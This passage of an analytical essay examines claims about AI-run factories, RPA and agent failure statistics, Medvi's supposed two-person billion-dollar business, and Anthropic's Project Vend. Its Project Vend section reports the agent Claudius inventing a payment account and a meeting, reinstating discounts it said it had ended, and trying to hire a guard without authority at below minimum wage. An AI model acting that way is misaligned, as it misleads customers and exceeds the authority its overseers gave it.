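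In October 2026 the Indian industrialist Harsh Goenka posted that AI runs Xiaomi's entire phone factory with no workers on the floor, and that the plant makes a new phone every second. *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) repeated both claims. But according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*, Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, gives the capacity as 10 million phones a year, which works out to one every 3.2 seconds if the plant runs nonstop.

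Xiaomi also says that assembly takes about six seconds, from circuit board to finished phone. Each phone must spend longer than that in the plant, because it goes through several rounds of tests. If six seconds is the interval between finished phones, the plant makes about 5.3 million a year, roughly half its capacity. If each of the 11 lines finished a phone every six seconds, the total would be 58 million, far above its capacity.

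The claim about workers is also too strong. In a video quoted by New Atlas, Lei said that "100% of the key processes are automated", but the quote doesn't specify how many other processes there are. Duc (2026) reports in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* that people still load components into machines and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. When the plant opened, Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) said only that robots did most of the work. Nobody outside Xiaomi seems to have published a count of the factory's workers or of the phones it actually makes.

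Reports on the carmaker Geely's plant in Xi'an have a similar gap. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) says the plant runs around the clock, and Global Times' *‘Tickets’ to visit Chinese factories are hard to get* (2026) says that its "core processes", including stamping, welding and painting, are fully automated. Neither mentions final assembly, where workers traditionally fit seats and wiring. Robots have long been good at welding. Weber notes that GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio, had automated more than 90% of its body welding by 1970.

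Manufacturers now also say that AI runs their plants. TCL's local manager calls the Guangzhou site "a truly AI-native factory", and Xiaomi's newer appliance plant in Wuhan needs very few workers or engineers, according to All About Industries. The AI tasks that companies describe in detail are narrower. At Changping, software adjusts the pressure of a glue pump when the weather makes the glue thicker or thinner. At a dark workshop in Shenyang, AI raises an alarm if it detects a fire or somebody smoking, which suggests that people are sometimes inside.

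Humanoid robots could eventually take over jobs like loading components, since they might fit into factories built for human bodies. Shenzhen Government Online described a viral video from late 2025 in which robots made by the Chinese company UBTECH march out of a warehouse in unison. The video is poor evidence that the robots can do factory work. A better test would be how many hours a robot can load parts before someone has to help it.

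### What makes unattended production possible

The successful factories mostly make a stable product. FANUC has made the same kind of cabinet for more than 20 years, so each fix that prevents a stoppage keeps saving time. Simplifying the product can also help. At Hamtramck, Cadillac cut the number of fasteners in one bumper system from 217 to 34, which left far fewer steps that could go wrong.

Their inputs are also consistent. Even at Fabco-Air, which makes many custom parts in small numbers, the machines start from standard metal bars, and an employee handles the variety by setting up each job before going home.

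High volume matters because the equipment is expensive. If Xiaomi spreads the cost of the Changping plant over five years, that cost comes to $6.60 a phone at 10 million phones a year, or $33 a phone at 2 million.

Finally, the factory has to find faults cheaply. Fabco-Air's cameras can compare each part with its specified dimensions, and bad parts go into a separate container. Without this check, a worn tool could produce scrap for a whole weekend.

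### How far an office meets the same conditions

Offices cost less to automate than factories because a company can start using agents without a $330 million building and can copy a working agent almost for free. Agents can therefore make sense for jobs that come up only a few times a month.

Automation has traditionally struggled with varied inputs. Invoices vary in ways that often stop an RPA script, much as a misplaced cable can stop a robot that follows fixed steps. Advocates of agents argue that language models can handle such variation better than older machines. This is a strong argument, because a model can read an invoice in a new layout without anyone programming that layout first.

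Factories provide some support for the idea of an autonomous enterprise. TCL now uses robots with cameras and AI to plug connectors into television sets, a job people used to do by hand. Xinhua's *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the sets pass inspection. However, the sets arrive one after another on a line, so they vary much less than the mail a company receives.

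Errors can also be harder to find in invoice processing than in a factory. TCL knows which two television sets in a thousand fail, but a company whose agent handles 99.8% of invoices correctly may not know which two in a thousand are wrong. The $45,000 invoice, for example, would have passed any check based on the same outdated procedure. Errors can be harder to contain too, because a factory can set a bad axle aside, but a wrong payment has already left the company.

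Language models may even make faults harder to find. When a crooked part jams a machine, the stoppage alerts somebody to the problem. An agent given an unusual invoice can often produce a plausible answer and carry on, so a mistake may go unnoticed.

Office tasks vary a lot in how easily their results can be checked. A company can readily confirm that two subsidiaries' accounts agree, and programmers can test code before they use it, but it is much harder to check whether a sales forecast was sensible or a customer complaint got a fair answer. A company that wants to leave agents alone overnight could copy Fabco-Air's routine for the tasks that are easy to check. People would check a few cases during the day, a separate program would test every result, and anything doubtful would wait until morning. Somebody would still have to write down what counts as a correct result and update that definition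 whenever the policy changes.

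## The sceptics' case from robotic process automation and hyperautomation

In the 2010s, before language models could read an invoice, many companies bought robotic process automation (RPA) to automate office work. It saved some of them money but did much less than its sellers had promised, and sceptics expect the same of AI agents.

### How a bot copies an order

Suppose a wholesaler takes orders through a web shop and keeps its accounts in an older program that cannot receive data from the shop. An employee retypes each order. A developer can record the employee's steps and have a script, usually called a bot, repeat them:

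1. Log in to the web shop and open the oldest unprocessed order.
2. Read the customer number, product code and quantity from the screen.
3. Switch to the accounting program and click "New order".
4. Enter the three values in the matching boxes and click "Save".
5. Mark the order as processed in the web shop and open the next one.

UiPath, the best-known RPA vendor, told investors that its robots log in to applications, take information from documents, fill in forms and update databases, according to the description on Renaissance Capital's site. The applications don't have to change, so a wholesaler can keep an accounting system it has used for 20 years.

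But the screens have to stay the same. The bot finds each box by its position or by a name in the program's code, and has no information about what the box is for. If an update renames the quantity box, the bot stops. If the update puts a discount box where the quantity used to be, a bot that relies on position may give the customer a 40% discount instead of 40 items.

Unusual orders cause trouble even when the screens don't change. If a customer writes "send half to our other branch", the script has no step for it. *RPA series* by Cox, who runs the vendor Enate, describes Enate software that passes such exceptions back to people so that developers don't have to write a rule for each one.

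### What hyperautomation added

RPA also needs information that is already in a computer. A 2017 presentation by the consultancy EY, *Robotics and its role in the future of work*, gives the example of an insurance claim, which may begin with several conversations and some supporting documents. A bot can take over only after employees have typed in the details.

In 2019 Gartner began to promote hyperautomation, which means automating every process that can be automated by combining RPA with AI and other tools. At the wholesaler, text recognition could read paper orders, and a machine learning model could separate orders from complaints. Process mining, which reconstructs how work gets done from software logs, could find the tasks that take the most time. The bot that copies orders would become one step in a longer automated process.

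This gave bots access to more information, but the wholesaler would have several products to connect and maintain, and a developer would still have to plan most of the steps in advance. Hyperautomation also aimed to automate the whole company rather than single tasks, which makes it a close forerunner of the autonomous enterprise.

### What RPA promised and what it saved

UiPath promised "a robot for every person", meaning software that would do the dull parts of each office worker's job. Some early projects saved a lot of time and money. Chris Lamberton of EY told UiPath about a project at a global insurer that cut the time to settle a claim from 10–15 days to one or two, and processing costs by up to 90%. In a survey for Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017), companies reported that RPA paid for itself in less than a year.

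Even in Deloitte's survey, RPA met or exceeded expectations on cost for only 59% of respondents, compared with 92% on compliance. EY's *Get ready for robots* (Lamberton, 2016) helps explain the difference. It estimates that a robot in Europe costs 10–20% as much as an employee but usually handles only parts of a process. If robots take over 30% of the work at 15% of the cost, the company saves about 25% overall.

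The company saves even that much only if it reorganises people's jobs. Otherwise, Lamberton warns, employees "drift off" into giving better service or doing more interesting work. Customers may benefit, but the payroll stays the same.

Upkeep reduces the savings further. UiPath's *Why RPA deployments fail* acknowledges that many companies expect robots to keep running without support. Suppose a bot saves half the time of an employee who costs €50,000 a year. If a developer who costs €80,000 spends one day a week repairing the bot, upkeep takes €16,000 of the €25,000 saved. According to EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in RPA*, some companies also use "supervisory bots" to watch the other bots, and these need maintenance too. Reliable figures on upkeep are scarce, so sceptics cannot say how often it cancelled out the savings.

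Investors expected more than they got. UiPath (2021) sold its shares to the public at $56 each, which valued the company at $31 billion, as Pressman (2021) reported in *Hot software startup UiPath erases the bad taste of a lower IPO*. Macrotrends' *UiPath* (2024) gives a record closing price of $85.12 in May 2021 and a price of $12.30 in September 2024, 78% below the offering price. Most of the fall came in the first year, when rising interest rates also hurt other software companies. A share price depends on how much growth investors expect, so it could have fallen even if the bots worked just as well throughout.

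### Where the 30–50% failure figure comes from

Articles about RPA often state that 30–50% of projects fail. The figure comes from Lamberton's 2016 paper, which says that EY had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The paper does not give the number of projects or define failure.

EY probably also saw a disproportionate number of failures, since companies often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong. If 20 of every 100 first projects fail, and EY sees all 20 but only a third of the 80 successes, about 43% of the projects it sees will be failures, more than twice the true rate.

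Later versions made the remark sound like research. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the same range to "an EY study" and left out the words "as many as". *Automation*, from the advisory firm ISG, mentions "some studies" that report a failure rate of up to 50%, probably a reference to the same remark.

The figure is best read as an experienced consultant's impression that first attempts often went badly. Lamberton blamed poor planning rather than the technology, and EY sells help with planning. Some of the projects counted as failures may only have been late. In one of the paper's examples, three common mistakes stretch a job of two to four weeks to 10 to 15 weeks, and Lamberton notes that such delays can lead senior managers to withdraw their support.

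### Old promises and relabelled products

Sceptics point out that many of the firms that promoted robotic process automation and hyperautomation now promote agents. EY told companies in 2016 that they would get a "virtual workforce", much as Microsoft now promises "digital colleagues". Gartner has moved from hyperautomation to autonomous business, and UiPath sells agents as well as bots. Their past optimism is a good reason to ask for customer results before believing a forecast, though it doesn't prove them wrong about agents.

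Some products sold as agents may be RPA software under a new name. Gartner criticises this as "agentwashing", a term that also covers renamed chatbots. Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real", but its announcement did not explain how it counted them.

A vendor could add a chat window to the wholesaler's order-copying bot and sell it as an "order agent". An employee could then start the bot by typing a request, but the bot would run the same script as before. A buyer could test for this by moving a box on the order form and seeing whether the product still works.

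Relabelled software can still be useful. Gartner recommends ordinary automation for routine workflows and agents for work that involves decisions. A wholesaler whose orders all look alike may need only a bot, and the main harm from the new label may be a higher price.

### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In the same June 2025 announcement, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said most projects were early experiments driven by hype.

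This is a prediction, though news reports often treat it as a measured failure rate. The announcement cites a poll in which 3,412 attendees of a Gartner webinar were asked how much their organisations had invested in agents. Of these, 19% reported significant investment and 42% conservative investment. The poll had no question about cancellations.

A company can also benefit from agents even if it cancels most of its projects. If it runs ten cheap trials and stops six, it may have found four good uses for them. Gartner's forecasts can change quickly, too. In its June announcement, Gartner predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028, but two months later it predicted a similar share for 2026.

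Gartner has kept its forecast that 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) repeats it in an article about a talk that a Gartner analyst gave in Japan in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a count of actual cancellations yet, and the early signs are mixed. According to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), almost four in ten companies are over budget on AI, but 85% plan to spend more next year.

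### The MIT report on failed pilots

The most famous figure in the sceptics' case comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which states that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops technology for connecting agents. Headlines turned the figure into a claim that 95% of pilot projects fail, and technology shares fell sharply that week, as Kahn (2025) reported in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

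Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They reported how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
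| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom-right cell, including the 80% that never tried a task-specific tool. In a critique, the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded (Wiblin, 2026). Among organisations that piloted general-purpose AI, 80% succeeded.

The report also gives two definitions of success. A note to the chart requires users or executives to have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and says that the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that met its targets could therefore fail the first definition if no user or executive had remarked on such an effect.

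Wiblin infers that the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed. If it was three, and the 52 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%. The sample was not random, and the researchers call the figures only "directionally accurate".

By contrast, three out of four business leaders reported positive returns on generative AI in an online survey from the same year (Wharton, 2025). However, leaders who approved the spending have a reason to call it a success.

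The MIT report is an odd source for an argument against agents, because it recommends them. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on tools that do not learn from feedback or fit the way people work, and they propose agents as the solution, including NANDA's own technology. They also found savings of $2–10 million a year at some companies that had stopped paying outside firms for customer service and document processing. This was mostly back-office work, which RPA vendors had also targeted.

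### How much of the comparison still holds

Agents can deal with much of the variation that stopped bots. If an update moves the quantity box, an agent can find it by reading the labels. It can also read the note about the other branch and split the order in two, although no developer planned for that request. An insurer's agent could work from a recording of the customer's first phone call, so employees would not have to type in the details. So RPA's trouble with changing screens is a poor guide to how agents will perform.

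The failure figures are also old for a technology that changes this fast. Many of the pilots in the MIT report probably used models from 2024. In June 2025, Verma was pessimistic about "current models", which she thought could not pursue complex business goals on their own. Anthropic's newest models now complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, so Gartner's doubts about capability are much less convincing.

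Its worries about costs and unclear value have held up better. TechSpot reports Gartner's finding in October 2026 that only 3% of organisations were exceeding their targets for cost savings from AI productivity. Kelly (2026), in *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, describes the 3% as achieving their "desired cost savings", which would include companies that only met their targets. Either way, some of the other 97% may have saved money, but less than they had hoped.

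More companies report some benefit. In a PwC survey of chief executives that TechSpot also cites, 56% had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI by January 2026, so the other 44% may have seen at least one. According to *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026), the consultancy BCG found that nearly half of companies were getting meaningful value by September, up from about 5% in 2025. A jump that large may partly reflect a change in what BCG counted. The gains were concentrated in narrow uses, as they had been with RPA.

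Companies also still struggle to turn saved time into saved money. In 2016 Lamberton described employees who drifted into other work after a bot took over their tasks, and boards that could not get a simple answer about what RPA would cost and return. Ten years later, 78% of the 297 heads of human resources in a Gartner survey said their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value. Only 21% of the time AI freed up went into more innovative work.

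Better management seems to help. Kitson (2026), in *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*, reports that 81% of AI projects paid off at the companies Gartner calls high performers, which track their returns closely. Low performers could not tell whether 29% of their projects had produced any result. Part of this gap may come from how Gartner chose the two groups, but a company that does not measure a project is unlikely to know when to stop it.

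Upkeep is likely to change more than it shrinks. The wholesaler would no longer need a developer every time a screen changed, but someone would have to update the agent's instructions when the discount policy changed and check that the agent had split orders correctly. If the employee who used to retype the orders takes on this work, customers may get better service, but the wholesaler still pays the same salary plus the cost of the agent.

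## Whether one or two people have built a billion-dollar company

The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from older software and from large companies, which have to fit new tools around existing staff and systems. A founder starting a new company doesn't have that problem, so a very small company could show sooner what AI makes possible. The best-known candidate is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. On 2 April 2026, the New York Times reported that Medvi had sales of $401 million and a profit of $65 million in 2025, and was on track for $1.8 billion of sales in 2026. It had two full-time employees, founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot. Altman reportedly said afterwards that the bet had been won.

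### What AI did and what other companies did

Medvi mainly sells GLP-1 drugs, the class of appetite-reducing drugs that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. Its versions are compounded, meaning a pharmacy mixes them and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved them.

Gallagher used AI to write code, make advertisements and handle customer service. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Grok among the tools, along with Midjourney and Runway, which generate images and video. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi also paid contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies.

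AI did work for Medvi that a new online shop would otherwise hire programmers, designers and support staff to do, which may have saved the company dozens of salaries. It did not do the work that requires a medical licence or a pharmacy. A clinician working through OpenLoop decides whether each customer gets a prescription.

Gallagher seems to see the business much the same way. When critics attacked the profile, he compared them to cavemen discovering fire and said they were only now learning about "white label, drop shipping, and affiliate marketing". A white-label seller puts its own brand on another company's service. In drop shipping, the supplier sends the goods straight to the customer. Affiliates are outside marketers who earn a commission for each customer they bring in. All three practices are much older than ChatGPT, and they explain a good part of how Medvi could operate with so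 few employees.

### How many people Medvi depends on

Medvi's own figures give a rough idea of how much work it buys. If it sold $401 million of products and kept $65 million, its costs were about $336 million, very little of which could be two salaries. Much of that must have gone on drugs and advertising space. But if even a quarter of it, $84 million, paid for people's time at $100,000 a year each, Medvi would have depended on the equivalent of 840 full-time workers. It certainly depended on more than two, though the true number could be far from 840.

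This makes the story's comparison of Medvi with Hims & Hers, a larger company in the same business, unfair. Hims & Hers had revenue of $2.4 billion and 2,442 staff, or about $1 million per employee, while Medvi had $200 million per employee. If the 840 hypothetical workers joined Medvi's payroll, its figure would fall to about $480,000, roughly half that of Hims & Hers. Hims & Hers probably buys some work from outside too, so a fair comparison would need to count outside workers at both companies.

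The hours that OpenLoop's clinicians spend on Medvi's patients belong in the count of Medvi's labor, even if the same clinicians also see other sellers' patients. A defender of Medvi could compare OpenLoop to a payment processor, a shared service whose staff nobody would count. But a payment processor can handle another thousand payments with almost no extra human work, whereas another thousand patients take up clinicians' time. The contract engineers and account managers are easier to count because they work on Medvi's own software and accounts.

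### What Medvi might be worth

Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* quotes the Times describing Medvi as "a $1.8 billion company". That figure is a forecast of one year's sales, though a reader could easily mistake it for a valuation. Medvi had no official valuation. No investor had bought shares at a known price, and nobody had bought the company.

To be worth $1 billion, Medvi would have to sell for about 15 times its 2025 profit. A buyer might well pay that for a company growing this fast. If sales reached $1.8 billion in 2026 and Medvi still kept 16% as profit, it would earn about $290 million, and $1 billion would be only three and a half times that.

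A buyer would also have to consider how long those earnings could last. US law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs, except in cases such as shortages. In December 2024 and February 2025, the FDA declared an end to the shortages of the two main GLP-1 ingredients. Many sellers then switched to "personalized" versions with an added ingredient such as vitamin B12 and argued these were not copies. On 1 April 2026, the day before the Times published its profile, the FDA said such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient.

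Suppose a buyer expects Medvi to make $290 million a year in profit if it survives, but sees an even chance that regulators will soon shut it down. The expected profit is then $145 million a year, and a price of $1 billion is about seven times that. That multiple is still not absurd, so Medvi could plausibly have been worth a billion dollars in the spring of 2026. A buyer who thought the legal risk was higher could have valued it at a small fraction of that.

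Medvi's sales figures are better supported than its value. The Times said Medvi let it see financial records to verify revenue and profit. Some people on LinkedIn still doubted the numbers, and Buntz reports that one thought the website had far too few visitors for the number of customers Medvi claimed. An accountant there suggested an independent audit.

### The FDA's warning

The profile did not mention that the FDA had sent Medvi a warning letter about six weeks earlier, on 20 February 2026. The agency's main objections were to the website medvi.io, where pictures of Medvi-branded drugs suggested that Medvi made them, which it did not. Claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" also implied, falsely in the FDA's view, that the agency had approved or evaluated the products. The FDA warned that it could seize products or seek a court order if Medvi did not correct the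 violations.

BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* describes a wave of letters to smaller telehealth companies, and Moon, Alkire and Close name Medvi among the recipients of such letters. The FDA's *Kin Meds* (2026), a letter to another seller dated the same day as Medvi's, makes the same two complaints in largely standard wording. It explains that a compounded drug is legally "misbranded" if its advertising is false or misleading in any respect, and gives the company 15 working days to reply with the steps it has taken.

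An FDA warning letter sets out the agency's position and invites a response. No court had ruled on the claims, and the complaints concerned advertising, not harm to a patient. The letter is still directly relevant to whether one or two people have built a billion-dollar company, because the FDA objected to how Medvi described the products that brought in most of its revenue.

### Fake doctors and altered photographs

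In May 2025, long before the profile, the technology site Futurism reported that Medvi's website showed AI-generated patients and "before and after" weight-loss pictures. Somebody had used AI to swap the faces in photographs that had circulated online for years. The site also displayed the logos of the New York Times, Bloomberg and Forbes, although none of them had covered the company. One doctor on the site, Tzvi Doron, told Futurism he had no connection with Medvi and asked it to remove his name.

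Gallagher admitted to the Times that the early site had used such pictures. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* quotes the passage in which the profile treated them as a shortcut he had since fixed by using photographs of real customers. But Futurism found that Medvi was still using AI-made patient pictures.

The day after the profile appeared, Buntz searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active ads mentioning Medvi. Many ran under the names of doctors who apparently did not exist. A "Dr. Robert Whitworth" promoted an erectile dysfunction drug from a Facebook page that was categorized as an "Entertainment website" and listed a Montana address that does not seem to exist. Another ad came from a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Business Insider separately found that one supposed doctor's profile was linked to an Angolan phone number and had earlier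 been associated with a gospel musician.

Forrester objects that making deceptive advertisements is not the kind of efficiency that the story of AI replacing employees depends on. The objection is fair, but honest advertisements made with the same tools would also have saved Medvi from hiring designers. Nobody has shown how many of its customers came through the misleading ads, so it is unclear how large the company would have become without them.

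### Medvi's reply

Medvi answered its critics in a statement on 8 April. Gallagher said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate marketing agency, that the company's real website was medvi.org, and that the agency had removed the outdated text. "My company MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA," he wrote. He also said Medvi had only recently learned of ads showing possibly AI-generated doctors and had banned such ads.

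This defence has some merit, because affiliates write their own advertisements and a company with two employees would struggle to read thousands of them. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising.

Several details count against it. The FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" and used a Medvi email address. Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that medvi.org itself showed the same branded bottles in December 2025, when the FDA reviewed medvi.io. A page on medvi.org still showed AI-generated doctors in Medvi lab coats after the statement came out. Medvi did not answer when Dupré asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over medvi.io.

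The claim of recent discovery also doesn't fit well with what Gallagher had said a few days earlier. By 3 April he was publicly comparing the fake doctors to ordinary stock photographs. Medvi's site also carried a disclaimer that people in its advertisements might be "actors or AI portraying doctors". After Business Insider put its findings to Gallagher, the number of active ads fell from over 5,000 to about 2,800. Medvi or its affiliates could evidently take ads down quickly after a complaint.

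The Times later added an editors' note to the profile, but other outlets had already repeated the story as proof that AI had made most employees unnecessary.

### The lawsuits

The profile also left out lawsuits that bear on Medvi. Their claims remain allegations.

The largest potential cost comes from *James v. Medvi LLC*, filed in federal court in California on 20 March 2026. The plaintiff accuses Medvi of benefiting from spam that affiliates sent, and seeks $1,000 for each illegal email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If each person received one such email and the court awarded the full amount, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its 2025 profit.

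An earlier case, *Siuksta v. MEDVi, LLC*, relied on a federal law against unwanted calls and messages. Medvi did not appear in court to defend itself, and the plaintiff later dropped the case.

A third lawsuit names OpenLoop and a pharmacy, Triad Rx, as defendants, but not Medvi. The plaintiff reports buying tablets of the weight-loss drug tirzepatide through Medvi and says there is no evidence the body can absorb the drug in that form. The complaint describes Medvi as one of dozens of online storefronts in a network that OpenLoop operates, at least a dozen of them nearly identical. If that is accurate, a rival could set up a similar storefront with the same suppliers, and Medvi's main advantage would be its skill at finding customers. Investors would probably pay less for such a company than for one with its own product.

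Medvi is also exposed to problems at its suppliers. Its customers have to trust that their medical records are safe even when another company stores them. In January 2026 an attacker broke into the systems of OpenLoop, one of Medvi's suppliers, and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. OpenLoop told the Texas authorities that the breach had affected at least 68,160 people in that state.

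### Medvi after April

Medvi's products were still on the market in the summer. *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), a paid advertisement from 29 June, promotes Medvi's erectile dysfunction drug and discloses that the publisher may earn a commission on purchases. Medvi therefore still seemed to be getting customers through affiliates nearly three months after blaming them for its problems, though the advertisement doesn't show how well the company was selling.

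Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that the FDA sent another 25 warning letters to telehealth companies that month.

Medvi has claimed more than 500,000 patients on its site, twice the 250,000 customers it reported for the end of 2025. But a running total of everyone who has ever signed up can double while the number of paying customers grows much less. To reach the forecast $1.8 billion in annual sales, Medvi would need to average $150 million a month, compared with $33 million a month in 2025. As a private company, Medvi does not have to publish its results, so the public may never be able to check whether it met the forecast.

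### Base44, Polsia and OpenClaw

People often mention three software companies or projects alongside Medvi. Investors expected the first one-person billion-dollar company to sell software, so these three fit the forecast better than Medvi does in that respect.

Base44 lets people build apps by describing what they want in ordinary language. The Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo started it alone and sold it to the website company Wix about six months later, in June 2025, for $80 million. By then it had grown to about eight employees. The sale price is firmer evidence of value than any estimate for Medvi, but it is only 8% of a billion dollars.

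Nighttime outages are one reason to hire. While Shlomo ran Base44 alone, he woke every few hours during the night to check that the servers were still running. An outage at 3 a.m. could stop his customers' businesses as well as his own. Monitoring software can raise an alarm, and an agent can now fix many faults, but somebody has to be available when the fix fails. A larger company would divide the nights among several engineers.

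Polsia sells AI agents that are meant to set up and run small businesses. It has one employee and uses an outside "virtual team". Whether it counts as a one-person company depends on whether that team does work an employee would normally do, such as writing Polsia's code or answering its customers. Polsia has a commercial reason to keep its payroll at one, because hiring many staff would weaken its claim that its software can replace them. It does not seem to have announced a billion-dollar valuation.

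The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, by contrast, built OpenClaw as a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It became very popular within a few months. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents, and he announced that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support.

OpenAI announced a job for Steinberger and support for the project, not the purchase of a company at a stated price, though some headlines called it an acquisition. His pay would also reflect his future work, so it would not measure what OpenClaw was worth as a business. Volunteers had also contributed code. OpenClaw does show that one programmer with AI tools can start something that millions of people hear about within weeks. Getting that much attention used to be one of the hardest parts of building a valuable company,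 though turning attention into revenue is another hard part.

### Whether the forecast has come true

The table applies the tests of price and headcount to all four.

| Candidate | People on the payroll | Best available figure | Main reason it does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi | 2 | $401 million of sales in 2025, with $1.8 billion forecast for 2026 | No valuation or sale, and outsiders do much of its work |
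| Base44 | About 8 when sold | Sale price of $80 million | Price and headcount |
| Polsia | 1, plus a "virtual team" | No known billion-dollar valuation | Price, and possibly headcount |
| OpenClaw | None as a company | No announced purchase price | OpenAI hired its maker and did not announce buying a business |

Altman forecast a one-person company valued at a billion dollars, and by early December 2026 no company had demonstrably met that description. Medvi comes closest. It may have passed a billion dollars in value, and its annual revenue will pass a billion if its sales forecast holds, but it qualifies only under a looser standard that allows a founder and a brother and ignores everyone outside the payroll. A company could also meet that standard by moving all its staff to a contractor just before they were counted.

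No stronger candidate seems to have emerged. The unnamed two-person startups that Amodei mentioned in May 2026 may include Medvi, since the profile had appeared the month before. If so, his remark is not separate evidence.

If an investor who had examined the accounts bought shares in a solo founder's company at a billion-dollar valuation, the price would no longer be in doubt. The founder would then need to publish what the company pays contractors, agencies and service firms, and for what work. Spending of $2 million a year on such help would make a convincing case and quickly change this verdict, while $200 million would make the company look much more like Medvi.

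The forecast could easily come true soon, because software has become much easier to build since Shlomo sold Base44, and investors have often valued young AI companies highly. But Medvi is weak evidence for it, because its founder used AI in place of a marketing department and a team of programmers and bought everything else from other people, as businesses have done for hundreds of years.

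## Whether AI agents can run a business on their own

Medvi's founder used AI for particular jobs but still ran the company. Several experiments, some with real money and customers, have tested whether agents can run a business on their own. So far, agents have kept small shops open with a lot of human help, usually without making a profit.

### Anthropic's office shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents, let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over the chat program Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

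Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that lost money under an AI agent called Claudius. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them below cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

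On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not work out what had triggered the confusion.

Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven machines with over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but none had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

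### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better business: weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius now used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was among the most useful changes.

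Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each helped. The customers had also grown tired of haggling. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents used the same model.

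Neither agent saw a problem when an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of January's onions in advance. A colleague then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum.

The Wall Street Journal's reporters were harder on the system when Anthropic let them test it in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the company's next trial as a marketplace, so it did not directly test whether Claudius had become a better shopkeeper.

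### A simulated year of selling snacks

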